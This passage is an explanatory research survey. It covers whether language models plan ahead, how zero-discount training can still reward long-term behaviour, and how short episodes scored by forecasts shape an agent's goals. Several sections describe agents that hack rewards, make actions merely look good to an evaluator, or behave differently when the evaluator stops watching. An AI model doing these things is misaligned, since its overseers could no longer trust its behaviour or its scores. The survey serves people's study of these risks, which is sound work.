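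Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. In one task, a model completed a sentence about someone who handles financial records. To write "an" instead of "a", it had to represent "accountant" already. Among the Qwen-3 models they tested, those with 14 billion parameters or more did this reliably. Removing the representation of the planned word made the correct "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the whole line to fit it.

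Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, rhyme couplets. A classifier could predict the second line's rhyme from the larger models' activity at the end of the first line. Ma and Rui then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of attempts. The other models kept relying on the rhyming word in the first line. So a classifier that can predict a model's later output is not enough to show that the model is planning.

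How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that in grammar tasks, a model's activity before it wrote a token mainly concerned the next few tokens. In path-finding tasks, that activity contained information about much later tokens.

### Long-term incentives with γ = 0

Setting γ to 0 does not always remove the long-term incentives from training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

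| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more on the current step, so a learner with γ = 0 should defect. But an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates.

A simple policy-gradient learner almost always defected. Q-learning with γ = 0, however, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The Q-learning agent couldn't observe its previous action, and it usually repeated the same action many times. It therefore mostly got −0.5 while defecting and 0 while cooperating, so the two actions could seem about equally good. It learned to sacrifice immediate reward without reasoning about the future.

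Selection between learners had a similar effect. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of policy-gradient learners with γ = 0 and regularly replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. Large groups often ended up cooperating, because learners that had cooperated earlier got more reward when selection took place. Developers who train several agents and keep the one with the best long-run results may have the same effect, although Carlsmith notes such selection can be much weaker than direct training.

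Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where selection between learners made predictions more accurate sooner but also changed users' interests more. The developer of a supposedly one-step system therefore has to check the whole training process for ways later events can influence it.

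Carlsmith distinguishes the period that developers call an episode from the period over which training pushes the agent to optimise. A developer may call one day an episode even though the algorithm rewards the agent for acting that day in ways that help it the next.

### Short episodes and long-term goals

Developers may also deliberately use short episodes to train an agent to optimise for the long term. In an example from Carlsmith, a company wants an AI to maximise its profit over the next year. Scoring each attempt after a year would take too long, so the company rewards actions that seem likely to raise profit. The evaluator's forecasts then determine how far ahead the agent has to look, even if each episode lasts only minutes.

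The agent might learn to care about the company's long-term profit, or only about the evaluator's next score. If the evaluator judges well, both kinds of agent can reason about the same distant consequences and score highly. They may behave differently when the evaluator makes a mistake or stops watching. Carlsmith also worries that forecasts are less precise than observed outcomes. An evaluator may correctly predict that a company will do well in three years but fail to predict the harm it will do to others. Training can then produce an agent with a long-term goal that ignores this harm, without the evaluator noticing.

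Carlsmith thinks an agent that cares only about its next score can still be useful for long projects. Suppose someone wants to earn a billion dollars legally and ethically within about a year but doesn't know how. An AI proposes one step at a time and cares only about the reward for each proposal. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI's best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the goal. It has to reason about the coming year even though it doesn't care how the year turns out. If the person judges badly, the AI will probably propose plans that look good but fail, which Carlsmith considers less dangerous than plans for gaining power.

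He acknowledges several weaknesses in this idea. People may be unable to check the steps of the hardest tasks, and developers may be unable to ensure that an agent cares only about its next score. Someone could also turn such an agent into a long-term optimiser fairly easily, and agents trained directly on long-term results may perform better. Shah's defence of approval, like the billion-dollar example, requires an overseer who can recognise a good step.

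### Five set-ups compared

The practical question is where the foresight in a score comes from and whether the agent can influence it:

| Set-up | Whose foresight | Do later events reach the score? | Remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 on the raw reward | Nobody's | No | Get the next reward, whatever it costs later |
| γ = 0 on a person's forecast | The person's | No, if the person scores before seeing the outcome | Take actions that the person expects to turn out well, or make them look that way |
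| γ = 0 on a frozen critic | The critic's, from earlier experience | No, only events from before the freeze | Take actions that the critic values, including ones it overrates |
| γ = 0 on a critic retrained on the agent's outcomes | The critic's, from the agent's own experience | Yes, after retraining | Much the same as in full reinforcement learning |
| Full reinforcement learning | The training algorithm's, and any that the agent learns | Yes | Raise later rewards, including through multi-step hacks |

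Training an agent on a score that omits later effects can worsen its long-term results. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes an attempt to train an agent to run a business well over 90 days. The developers first trained it only on how many onions to order each morning, and scored each order separately. The scores rose, but the value of the business after 90 days fell. The scores left out how orders affect one another. Products that share a truck count towards the same minimum order, unsold stock ages from one day to the next, and all purchases draw on the same cash.

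The two critics differ when the agent discovers something new. If the agent finds a hack by chance, as in the camera example, a retrained critic can learn to score it highly. A frozen critic keeps its old scores, so it would not reinforce the hack, but it would also fail to reinforce a legitimate improvement.

A human overseer can move from the second row of the table towards the fourth by learning from results. An overseer who sees that a high reward often follows a certain kind of first step will tend to approve of that kind of step next time. If the reward came from a hack that the overseer didn't notice, the approval encourages the hack, even though the overseer still scores every action before seeing its outcome.
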